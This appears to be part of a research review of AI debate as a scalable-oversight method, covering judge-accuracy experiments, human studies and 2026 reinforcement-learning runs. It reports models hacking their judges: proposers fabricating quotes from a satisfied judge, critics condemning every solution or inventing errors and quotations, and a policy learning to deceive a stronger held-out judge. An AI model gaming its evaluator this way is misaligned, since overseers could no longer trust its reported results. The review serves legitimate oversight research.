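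| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone (debater, judge) | Gain over consultancy | Judge checked: consultancy, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5%, 12.5% | 14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5%, 28.8% | 15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| Qwen3.5 122B, 35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | 14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| gpt-oss 120B, 20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | 1.4 | 82%, 31% |
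| Qwen3.5 35B, Qwen3 4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

Most of the gain came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. With the Gemini pair, wrongly accepted answers fell from 18.3% to 8.3% of all verdicts. Reducing these errors is more useful for training than reducing wrong rejections, because accepting a wrong answer rewards the mistake, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

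One programming problem was to build a tree whose subtree sizes add up to a given number. The proposer's program rejected only totals below $n$, the number of nodes, although the smallest possible total is $2n-1$. Without a critic, the judge re-ran the examples from the problem statement, found no fault and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge rederived it and worked through a new three-node case, in which the program built a tree with a total of 5 when the required total was 3.

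Debate's advantage over consultancy depends heavily on the consultancy score. The judge's original instructions were to distrust the proposer's defence and look for an input on which the program fails. With shorter instructions, the 35B Qwen judge scored 8 points higher after consultancy and about the same after debate, which cut debate's advantage from 14.0 points to 7.3. Using the 122B model as the judge cut it to 3.3 points, or 1.9 with the shorter instructions, which is within the range of chance. The score after debate stayed between 0.833 and 0.847 throughout.

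### What the helpful critics had in common

Elasky and colleagues infer that debate helps under two conditions. The critic has to be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the answer, and the judge has to check the criticism instead of repeating it.

In both pairs that did not gain, the critic had almost no advantage over the judge. Being better at checking than at solving is not enough, since the models in every pair were. The judges in the two unsuccessful pairs also checked less often once a critic had spoken. In one case, a program printed 4 for an input of zero, where the right answer was 1, and the critic named that input. The gpt-oss judge wrote a table in which it credited the program with a special rule for zero. The program had no such line, but the judge accepted the program with 99% confidence.

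The researchers point out that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Both conditions held in three pairs and both failed in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. The checking rates come from a single model that read the transcripts, and no human checked its ratings.

The judge may have added little in the three successful pairs. After hearing the critic, it scored within 3 points of the critic's own verdicts, so a developer could have used those verdicts directly and done about as well. The judge is worth having if it can tell when the critic is wrong. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) measured this in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post they rewrote in June. For the larger Qwen pair on code, the judge's recall (roughly, the share of cases it got right) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Questions that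 defeat the critic are probably harder, which explains some of the drop, but the post still concludes that the judge is "likely just rubber stamping" much of the time. That is hard to reconcile with the high checking rates in the table, although a judge can carry out the steps of verification and still be led to the critic's conclusion.

### Rebuttals, mathematics and an objection to the score

The speeches after the critic's opening rarely changed the verdict. In the successful pairs, judges who read only the answer and the opening criticism agreed with judges who read the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. Stopping after the opening criticism roughly halved the cost for the Opus pair, from $1.55 to $0.76 a puzzle. But in the original argument for debate, rebuttal matters most when one side is lying, and these experiments did not test that because the critic had no reason to mislead anyone.

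The June post adds three pairs on competition mathematics, bringing the total to five successes in eight pairs. The new success with gpt-oss, which had not gained on code, is weaker than it looks, because debate scored higher than consultancy (0.746 to 0.682) but no higher than showing the judge only the proposer's answer (0.750). The consultant's speeches had misled the judge, and adding a critic only undid that effect. With the smaller Qwen pair, the judge also did better with the answer alone (0.625) than with the full debate (0.575). Only the larger Qwen judge did better with a debate than with the answer alone.

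In the comments, a researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that macro-F1 gives higher scores to judges who use both labels evenly. In the invented example above, the coin-tosser outscores the judge who accepts everything, though neither knows anything. Consultancy makes judges more inclined to accept answers, so debate could score higher on macro-F1 without helping judges tell right answers from wrong ones. Elasky and colleagues replied with other measures. Plain accuracy rose by 10.8 and 10.9 percentage points on the puzzles and 7.6 for the larger Qwen pair on code. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, rose by 13 to 14 points. Guessing can't raise it above 50%. The original three results therefore hold on both measures. In mathematics, the two successful pairs gained only 2.5 and 5.0 points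 of plain accuracy.

The same commenter thought the method was a grader with extra scaffolding, not adversarial debate. The researchers agreed that it was not adversarial. In an earlier design of theirs, which was closer to a contest, two debaters each defended their own answer. Elasky and Nakasako reported in February 2026 that on programming tasks where both answers were wrong, the judge's verdicts were 11% accurate after debate and 62% accurate after consultancy. When two confident debaters answered each other's objections, the judge tended to decide as if one of them had to be right.

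Faulty answer keys also contributed to those early failures. Elasky and colleagues later found at least one flaw in 646 of the 1,140 tasks in the original benchmark. One task asked for a series covering a range of dates, including the first and last, but the expected output in its test was one day short. Such errors hurt debate more than consultancy, because a critic can truthfully predict that a correct program will fail the test.

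### Resolving disagreements instead of debating them

Debaters might do better by cooperating rather than opposing each other. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws on human mediation. Two models that have given different answers look for the premise or step that causes their disagreement. After each exchange, either model may keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and the judge then decides.

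The researchers used 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions that exactly one of two strong models had answered correctly. The judges were two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B.

| What the judge saw | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 19.6% |
| A debate with fixed positions | 49.2% |
| Two independent cases | 57.0% |
| An attempt to resolve the disagreement | 62.1% |

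Debate did worse than two cases written independently, so on these questions the exchange itself lowered the judge's accuracy. The collaborative result is weak evidence about judging, because the models reached agreement at least 96% of the time and the judge almost always accepted their shared answer. The judge's accuracy was therefore close to the rate at which the two models agreed on the correct answer. In each pair, one model had been right more often than the other from the start, and always siding with that model would have scored 64.6%, better than any of the protocols.

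With more capable judges, resolution lost its advantage and debate was about 3 points ahead. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the models are broadly honest. They warn of "agreement traps", in which both models settle on a wrong answer. A judge who accepts any consensus would accept that answer.

### Judges who already believe something

A judge may start with a mistaken belief. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied this in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, using claims about COVID-19 and climate change, on which many people hold strong views. Debate did better than consultancy. In October 2026, Carro and colleagues used less familiar subjects, including supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules. For each of ten subjects, they wrote ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. Participants picked a statement,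 read a debate in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three short turns each, and picked again.

The study had 507 participants in five conditions. In the main result, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028) among the 92 who read a debate alone and then answered the same question. Among the 80 who questioned a single consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The changes of mind are more informative than the totals. Based on the percentages, 19 of the 54 people who began with the false statement switched to the true one after a debate, while only 4 of the 38 who began with the true statement abandoned it. After consultancy, 16 of 39 switched to the true statement and 18 of 41 abandoned it. Consultants moved people in either direction at about the same rate, and raised their average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100.

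The final scores are less impressive, because two people in five still chose the false statement after reading a debate, and the 9-point lead over consultancy could be chance in groups this small. The debate group also started below the 50% that guessing would give, so it had more room to improve. Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same subject. They scored 58.4%, which is not reliably better than guessing, so it is unclear whether the correction carries over to related questions.

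The results for model judges were mixed. These are the judges to whom the researchers gave no particular belief, with people for comparison.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
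| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

The researchers also instructed the judge models to hold a true or a false general belief about each subject, which lowered their starting accuracy to about 50%. Debate then raised accuracy by 10 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 7 points for GPT-4o, but barely changed it for Claude Sonnet 4. The accuracy of Claude judges with a false belief fell from 13.1% to 8.1%.

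### Votes and discussions

Carro and colleagues then combined the existing answers of 216 participants into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and counted each group's votes. The group members did not confer. Majority accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debates to 62.5% afterwards, or 65.3% when votes were weighted by confidence. Much of the rise came from the debates themselves, since the individual members had improved by 13 points. Confidence was also somewhat informative. Judgments made with at least 85 out of 100 confidence were right 75% of the time, though they made up only about a quarter of the total.

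Discussing a debate in small groups for 3 to 10 minutes did not improve people's scores, which were 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after.

For model judges, a panel's make-up mattered more than its size. Panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did worse when they had to reach a consensus, and panels of seven were no better than panels of three. In panels of copies that were allowed to disagree, a judge in the minority was more likely to give up a right answer (25.8%) than a wrong one (17.7%). Mixing models from different companies reversed this pattern, and discussion raised the accuracy of mixed seven-member panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. This fits the theoretical argument for juries whose members make different mistakes. But the mixed panels also had varied personas, so the benefit may not come from mixing models. The debaters also argued fixed statements instead of looking for the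 panel's weak points.

### Why people gained and models mostly did not

Most of the models were still far more accurate than the people, even after debate had made the models less accurate. A developer choosing a judge for these questions would pick Gemini 3 Flash over a member of the public. The people and the models differed in how debate changed the accuracy they started with.

Carro and colleagues think the most likely reason is a difference in knowledge. The participants knew little about fusion records or mirror molecules, and the debates gave them facts, much as quotations did in the hidden-text experiments. The models' training data probably included the same facts. If a judge is already right nine times in ten, an honest debater can correct few of its answers, but a persuasive dishonest one could mislead it on many.

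The models' beliefs were also artificial. Researchers instructed the models to answer from an assigned point of view and to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons. A model that kept its false belief may have been following the instruction to answer from that point of view, whereas a person who kept a false belief was actually unconvinced. Rahman and colleagues gave model judges human-like personas, and those judges outperformed both people and models without personas, so the way researchers induce a belief seems to matter a great deal.

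Assigned positions probably explain much of the contrast with the code and puzzle experiments, where some model judges gained a lot. In Carro and colleagues' debates, one debater always defended a true statement and the other a false one, so the judge could learn nothing from the mere fact that they disagreed. In Elasky and colleagues' three successful pairs, the critic chose its own side and was right between 78% and 91% of the time, so its verdict was strong evidence even without its reasons.

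Carro and colleagues also tentatively suggest that debate works best when the judge is moderately weaker than the debaters. Gemma 3 4B, the small model in the table, may have been too weak to follow the arguments, and Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debater in ability to need them. GPT-5.2 fits this explanation less well, because it was also close to the debater but still benefited from debate. The researchers did not deliberately vary the gap. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give people and models the same debates about facts that neither could know, once with assigned positions and once with a critic free to agree.

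### Measuring the gap

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) varied the gap in ability between judge and debaters. They gave models Elo ratings for general ability and measured how well a weaker overseer did against a stronger opponent in four games. One game was debate over questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The judge's performance rose with its general ability, while the debaters' performance stayed level, as expected when a stronger debater also faces a stronger opponent.

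In all four games, oversight succeeded less often as the overseen model became more capable relative to its overseer. At a fixed capability gap, debate had the highest success rate, at 51.7%, compared with 10% for finding backdoors hidden in code, according to a summary by the research institute IAIFI. This comparison probably overstates debate's advantage. The debate setup follows Kenton and colleagues, whose judges chose between two answers, so guessing would succeed about half the time, but it would be much less likely to find a backdoor.

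These experiments all used free-form debate, in which debaters write whatever they like, rather than recursive protocols, which divide a claim into parts. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) study the free-form format in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*. Engels and colleagues note that their version assumes both debaters will really oppose each other. Two copies of a model may not do so if the model hasn't been rewarded for winning.

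## 2026: reinforcement learning on debates

Most experiments on free-form debate had tested whether debate improves a judge's verdicts. Another goal of the 2018 proposal was to train a model whose opening answer is good enough to use without a debate. Earlier training on QuALITY stories couldn't test this because each debater was assigned an answer to defend, so only the judge's accuracy could be measured. In 2026, researchers trained models on judges' verdicts and measured how often the proposer's first answer was right.

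A proposer can improve while the judge becomes less accurate. Suppose 70% of a model's answers are right, and the judge accepts 90% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. If a harsh critic lowers those rates to 40% and 10%, the judge's accuracy falls from 75% to 55%. Right answers still earn 0.3 more reward than wrong ones on average, so training still favours them. If the critic can get every answer rejected, the difference disappears and the proposer learns nothing.

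### A critic that attacks every solution

Wells and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, as both proposer and critic on problems from the MATH collection. The judge was the weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The proposer wrote a solution, the critic attacked it and the judge ruled on it. A longer version added a rebuttal and a final speech by the critic. In both versions, the proposer became more accurate on new problems. It stayed more accurate than a proposer trained without a critic and less accurate than one trained on known answers.

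In the longer version, the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, whether or not it had found a mistake, and the judge accepted its criticisms. The critic had also learned to call a solution correct in its first speech and attack it in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues point out in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) that this model had largely mastered the problems before training. They think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. The gains came from a model whose reasoning was artificially limited, and from one run of each protocol.

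Speaking last may itself be an advantage. Carro and colleagues had debaters write at the same time because earlier evidence suggested that judges can favour the second of two speakers. In Wells and colleagues' experiment, the last speaker also earned reward only by getting the solution rejected.

### Imitating training with best-of-N

Reinforcement learning is expensive, so Gould and colleagues of the research group Arcadia Alignment looked for a cheaper way to compare protocols. They imitated training by selecting among samples:

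1. For each question, a model writes 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution.
2. A weaker judge estimates, for every pair, the probability that the solution is right.
3. The critic's selection favours critiques that lower this probability.
4. The proposer's selection favours solutions that still score well after the criticism.
5. The researchers calculate how often the selected solution is actually right.

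If the samples are ranked from 1 (worst) to $N$ (best), best-of-$n$ picks the one with rank $k$ with probability

$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^n$$

With 50 samples, the chance of picking the top one rises from 2% at $n = 1$ to 18% at $n = 10$. The researchers could therefore vary the pressure on each player separately without generating new text. Adding 20 rebuttals to each critique still took about 52,500 model calls and $500 per question, so the main experiment had only 28 questions, covering programming, grid puzzles and proofs in the formal language Lean. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the main debater.

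On the programming questions, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised the judge's approval while accuracy fell. Adding a critic removed this effect, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. On the puzzles, selecting by the judge's score alone improved accuracy by about 20 percentage points, and a rebuttal improved it further. On the Lean proofs, a critic improved results but a rebuttal worsened them, and letting the proposer think longer worked better than debate.

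Selecting the most damaging critiques made no measurable difference on average, but one programming example shows how it can help. A solution gave a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network. For a star with two arms of length one, the formula gives 6, but the correct value is 5. One critique checked this case and wrongly confirmed the 6, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being right. A stronger critique correctly rejected the formula, though it miscalculated the value as 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

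In a follow-up comment, one of the researchers said that averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a lot because it made the scores less noisy, but that picking the most damaging critique helped little, except on programming questions with a rebuttal.

Arcadia Alignment leaves open the possibility that training the critic helps. Its estimates became too noisy to detect small gains, and the debaters had no private reasoning, so critics often listed several false flaws before finding a real one. Selection also works on one question at a time, so unlike reinforcement learning, it can't discover a trick that fools the judge on every question.

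### DeepMind's debate game

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, ran the most thorough training experiment so far. They used mathematics problems similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems. The policy started slightly below that and soon overtook it. A round went as follows:

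1. The proposer reasons privately, then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The critic reads the problem and the solution, reasons privately, and writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge reads everything except the private reasoning and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right.
4. If $r$ is the share of votes for the proposer, the proposer earns $r$ and the critic earns $1 - r$.

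If the proposer gets six of the eight votes, it earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25. A critic that exceeds the word limit loses reward in proportion to the excess.

The same model plays both roles with different prompts. For each problem, the training system picks one turn at random, samples several versions of it and continues the debate from each one to a verdict. It then trains the model on that turn alone. The baseline is ordinary RLAIF, in which the judge reads the solution without a critique. A third version uses RLVR, with a program checking the final answer, to show roughly how much the policy could gain from a perfect signal. The other two versions use the correct answers only for measurement.

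### Detecting hacking in both directions

A proposer hacks the judge by getting wrong answers accepted, and a critic does so by getting right answers rejected. Kenton and colleagues tracked both with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), a measure of how closely the judge's verdicts follow the truth:

$$\text{MCC} = (t - f)\,\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{p(1-p)}}$$

Here $t$ is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, $f$ is the share of wrong answers it accepts, $p$ is the share of all answers it accepts, and $a$ is the proposer's accuracy. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. The table shows invented results for 100 answers, of which 70 are right.

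| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | All answers accepted | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 72% | 0.61 |
| Hacked by the proposer | 68 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 92% | 0.29 |
| Hacked by the critic | 30 of 70 | 1 of 30 | 31% | 0.39 |

In the experiment, the baseline followed the pattern of the second row. Its reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell steadily, and validation accuracy rose and then declined. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer. Accuracy climbed more slowly, levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there.

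### The 45% figure

| Training | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
|---|---|
| RLAIF, no critic | 72.63% |
| Debate | 74.74% |
| RLVR | 77.30% |

The headline result compares the gain from debate with the gain from checking answers:

$$\frac{0.7474 - 0.7263}{0.7730 - 0.7263} = \frac{0.0211}{0.0467} \approx 45\%$$

Debate therefore recovered nearly half of the performance lost to the judge's mistakes, though this amounts to about two percentage points. The size of the full gap is estimated from a single RLVR run. If the true RLVR peak were at the bottom of its 95% interval, 75.85%, the same two points would be 66% of the gap. The researchers put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 0.9987, but warn that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

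They consider the stability more important than the higher peak. The comparison of peaks is also generous to the baseline, because they located each run's peak by checking its answers. A developer with no answer key would not know when to stop and would probably train the baseline well past its best point.

Some of the stability may come from slower training, since a model that changes more slowly takes longer to find the judge's weaknesses. The researchers cut the learning rate by three quarters for debate to keep the two players stable, and only half of each batch trained the proposer.

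Kenton and colleagues looked for the cycles between honesty and lying that the 2018 paper had raised as a risk. They played proposers and critics from slightly earlier and later in training against each other. The proposer improved until about 40% of the way through training and the critic until about 25%, with no clear cycles after that.

### What the players learned to write

Without a critic, the proposer learned to write approving comments in the voice of the judge or of an imaginary opponent. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all by 60%. The judge's own explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

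In one problem, a boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile in order during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch, and the problem asks how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The proposer reasoned that any of the first seven letters might remain, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possibilities, and assumed that letter 9 always comes next. But letter 9 might already have been typed, or might arrive later in the afternoon. For each set of $k$ remaining letters from the first seven, there are $k + 2$ possible orders, for a total of 704. The proposer also made up quotes from a satisfied judge and an opponent who could find no flaws, and the real judge accepted 128.

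With a critic in the game, the proposer stopped doing this, but it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The critic often pointed out steps that the proposer had skipped or not justified. In one case, the proposer minimised an expression by using a value that no positive numbers could produce. The critic explained the error in a few sentences, and the judge worked through the algebra and rejected the solution.

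The critic also learned to quibble about wording, for example whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. This sometimes won it a few of the eight votes but rarely a majority. Its usual prompt told it to be an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but the reward overrode this instruction, and by the end it almost never conceded. Another prompt, which asked for the strongest case against the solution, led to the same behaviour.

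### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

The researchers then handicapped the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. The handicapped judge was much easier to hack. Its MCC stayed highest when the proposer could rebut the critique, was lower with a critique alone and was lowest with no critic. The proposer's accuracy followed the same order. With the rebuttal, accuracy came close to that of debate with the normal judge. In preliminary tests, adding a rebuttal had not helped the normal judge.

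This is some of the best evidence so far that a further exchange can make up for a weaker judge, though the researchers had hoped for better speeches. Facing the handicapped judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem. The proposer's rebuttal used bold type, capital letters and accusations. Even so, the judge focused more on the mathematics after both sides had argued.

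Kenton and colleagues say that hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) asked whether hacking depends on the gap between judge and policy or only on the judge's quality. Wang trained small Qwen models on school word problems, without critics, against judges that read the solution but had no reference answer. The table compares four of the twelve combinations, in two pairs that Wang chose in advance.

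| Policy | Judge | Judge's size relative to the policy | Steps until half fooled | Wrong answers accepted late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 3 billion | 6.3 times | 26 | 86% |
| 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 4.9 times | 90 | 54% |
| 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3.1 times | 19 | 99% |
| 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 2.0 times | 37 | 78% |

A judge is "half fooled" when it accepts half of the share of wrong answers that it rejected at the start. In both pairs, the stronger judge took longer to become half fooled, even though the other judge had a larger lead over its policy. That would not be expected if the size of the lead determined how quickly a judge is fooled. Across all twelve combinations, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were also less fooled by the end.

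Wang cautions that twelve combinations are too few to separate the two explanations formally. In all but one, the judge was at least as large as the policy, so the results provide little evidence about judges weaker than the policy, which are the main concern of scalable oversight. They do suggest that a developer should test several judges instead of choosing one by size, because judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three model families ended up being fooled at rates from 37% to 85%.

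### Models told to give wrong answers

In another test, Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to hide a subtle mistake in its solution and reach a wrong answer. At first it obeyed, sometimes clumsily; one solution included the remark "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training then taught it to ignore the instruction, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a mistake. Its accuracy reached about the same peak as before, both with and without a critic.

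With the handicapped judge, they also told the critic to argue for whichever verdict was false. Even with training, this critic kept inventing arithmetic errors, and the judge kept accepting them. The proposer's peak accuracy was still about the same as in a normal debate.

The researchers call this a mild test. A model can easily learn to ignore an instruction in its prompt when following it lowers its reward. A model that had learned a deceptive aim in earlier training might be harder to change, or might behave well only while lying was penalized.

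### Where the method failed

Before the researchers set word limits, the critic's speeches grew longer until it won on almost every problem. The judge was biased towards long, emphatic criticism, and the critic learned to exploit this. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, add that accuracy collapsed in these runs. The researchers now think that debate training leads to hacking the judge by default, unless the rules restrain the players.

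Limits of up to 150 words prevented the collapse, although at 150 words the critic was already more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game. Such short limits also keep an honest critic from properly explaining a subtle error, and few flaws in a long research report could be explained in 150 words.

Even with the limits, accuracy levelled off below the RLVR result, and the researchers don't know why. One experiment suggests that the judge was part of the problem. They held the proposer fixed and trained only the critic, using the correct answers. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong fairly well when rewarded for that, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. It could often tell whether a solution was right but had trouble convincing the judge, which may have been too inconsistent to learn from or too slow to change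 its verdict. In DeepMind's 2024 debates, where the models had no debate training, judges had also failed to act on correct criticism.

Two simpler remedies did worse than the baseline. In one, the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one. The proposer hacked this judge faster because the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness. In the other, the proposer had to write its solution in short numbered steps so the judge could check each one. Accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and then fell further. The researchers speculate that the format took the proposer's effort away from the mathematics.

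Splitting a solution into small steps did not by itself make the judge harder to fool, which matters for anyone hoping to combine debate with process supervision. But the experiment did not test process supervision, because the judge gave one verdict on the final answer, no step earned its own reward, and there was no critic to point out a faulty step.

It is also unclear whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment found no measurable benefit from optimising it, but in DeepMind's preliminary runs, debates with a fixed critic did no better than the baseline, and the researchers concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer. The results may differ because DeepMind used reinforcement learning and Arcadia used best-of-N. Kenton and colleagues found that persuading the judge generalises to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. A proposer trained with reinforcement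 learning can therefore pick up tricks that work across problems, and a fixed critic can't adapt to them. This problem doesn't arise with best-of-N because it doesn't produce such tricks.

### Whether the critic has to be honest

Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that a lying critic is not necessarily a problem, because only the proposer's first answer is kept after training. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the merits of the case. To withstand such attacks, the proposer has to write an overwhelmingly convincing solution. The previous test supports this view, since the proposer improved even though the critics were misled.

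But the argument works only if right answers survive the attacks more often than wrong ones, and this can fail, as it did in the runs without word limits. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that the critic's behaviour "does not necessarily inspire confidence". They say the critic has an advantage partly because it sees the solution before writing, while the proposer has to prepare for every possible objection.

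Using one model for both roles creates a further difficulty. Brown-Cohen and Kenton want accurate rewards mainly because a model rewarded for cheating may come to cheat more generally. But in their game, the model that will later answer users also earns reward for bluffing as the critic. The experiment measured only whether the final answers were right, so it is unknown whether the bluffing carries over to the model's other role. Separate models would avoid the problem but would need twice the memory.

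Another option is to pay the critic only for criticism that proves to be true. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, trained a critic to name the one claim or test case on which an output was most likely to fail. A separate checker then tested only that point. If the output failed, the critic earned 1 and the generator 0, and otherwise the reverse. This is enough in principle because an output meets all its requirements exactly when it meets the one it is most likely to fail:

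$$\max_{\text{generator}}\ \min_{\text{critic}}\ \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,c)\big]$$

Here $R$ is 1 if output $a$ for task $s$ passes the check $c$ that the critic picked. When an 8-billion-parameter model wrote eight-sentence biographies, this method raised the factual accuracy score from 0.653 to 0.889 with 77,000 checks. Checking every fact gave 0.867 and took 439,000 checks. A learned reward model reached 0.723. Wu and colleagues found that trained critics worked better than fixed ones.

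Harsh language does not increase this critic's reward, because the checker compares the disputed fact with Wikipedia or runs the test. The method therefore depends on having such a checker. DeepSeek's critique of critiques has the same goal but uses a model as the checker, and that model can also make mistakes.

### Beyond mathematics

All the training runs on debates used mathematics because its answers can be checked, but debate is meant for tasks without checkable answers. A critic can always find something to dislike in an essay or a research plan, and Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive or flattering one when there is no objective answer.

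Testing debate on mathematics may have made it look worse than it is, because the judge had to rule on the final answer rather than the reasoning. Even when a critic exposed a bad step, the answer could still be right by luck, so the judge had to work out the problem alone. If the judge had only needed to decide whether the argument held, it could have stopped at the bad step.

Checkable answers also let the researchers see that accuracy collapsed when the critic wrote at length, and adjust the rules until it stopped. On a task without such answers, they would have seen only the critic winning more often, which might equally mean that it had become better at finding mistakes. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a stronger judge, kept out of training, as a substitute for checkable answers. That would help to detect some failures, but in the 2026 experiments with reasoning judges, one policy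 trained only against a weaker judge learned to deceive a stronger one that was kept out of training.
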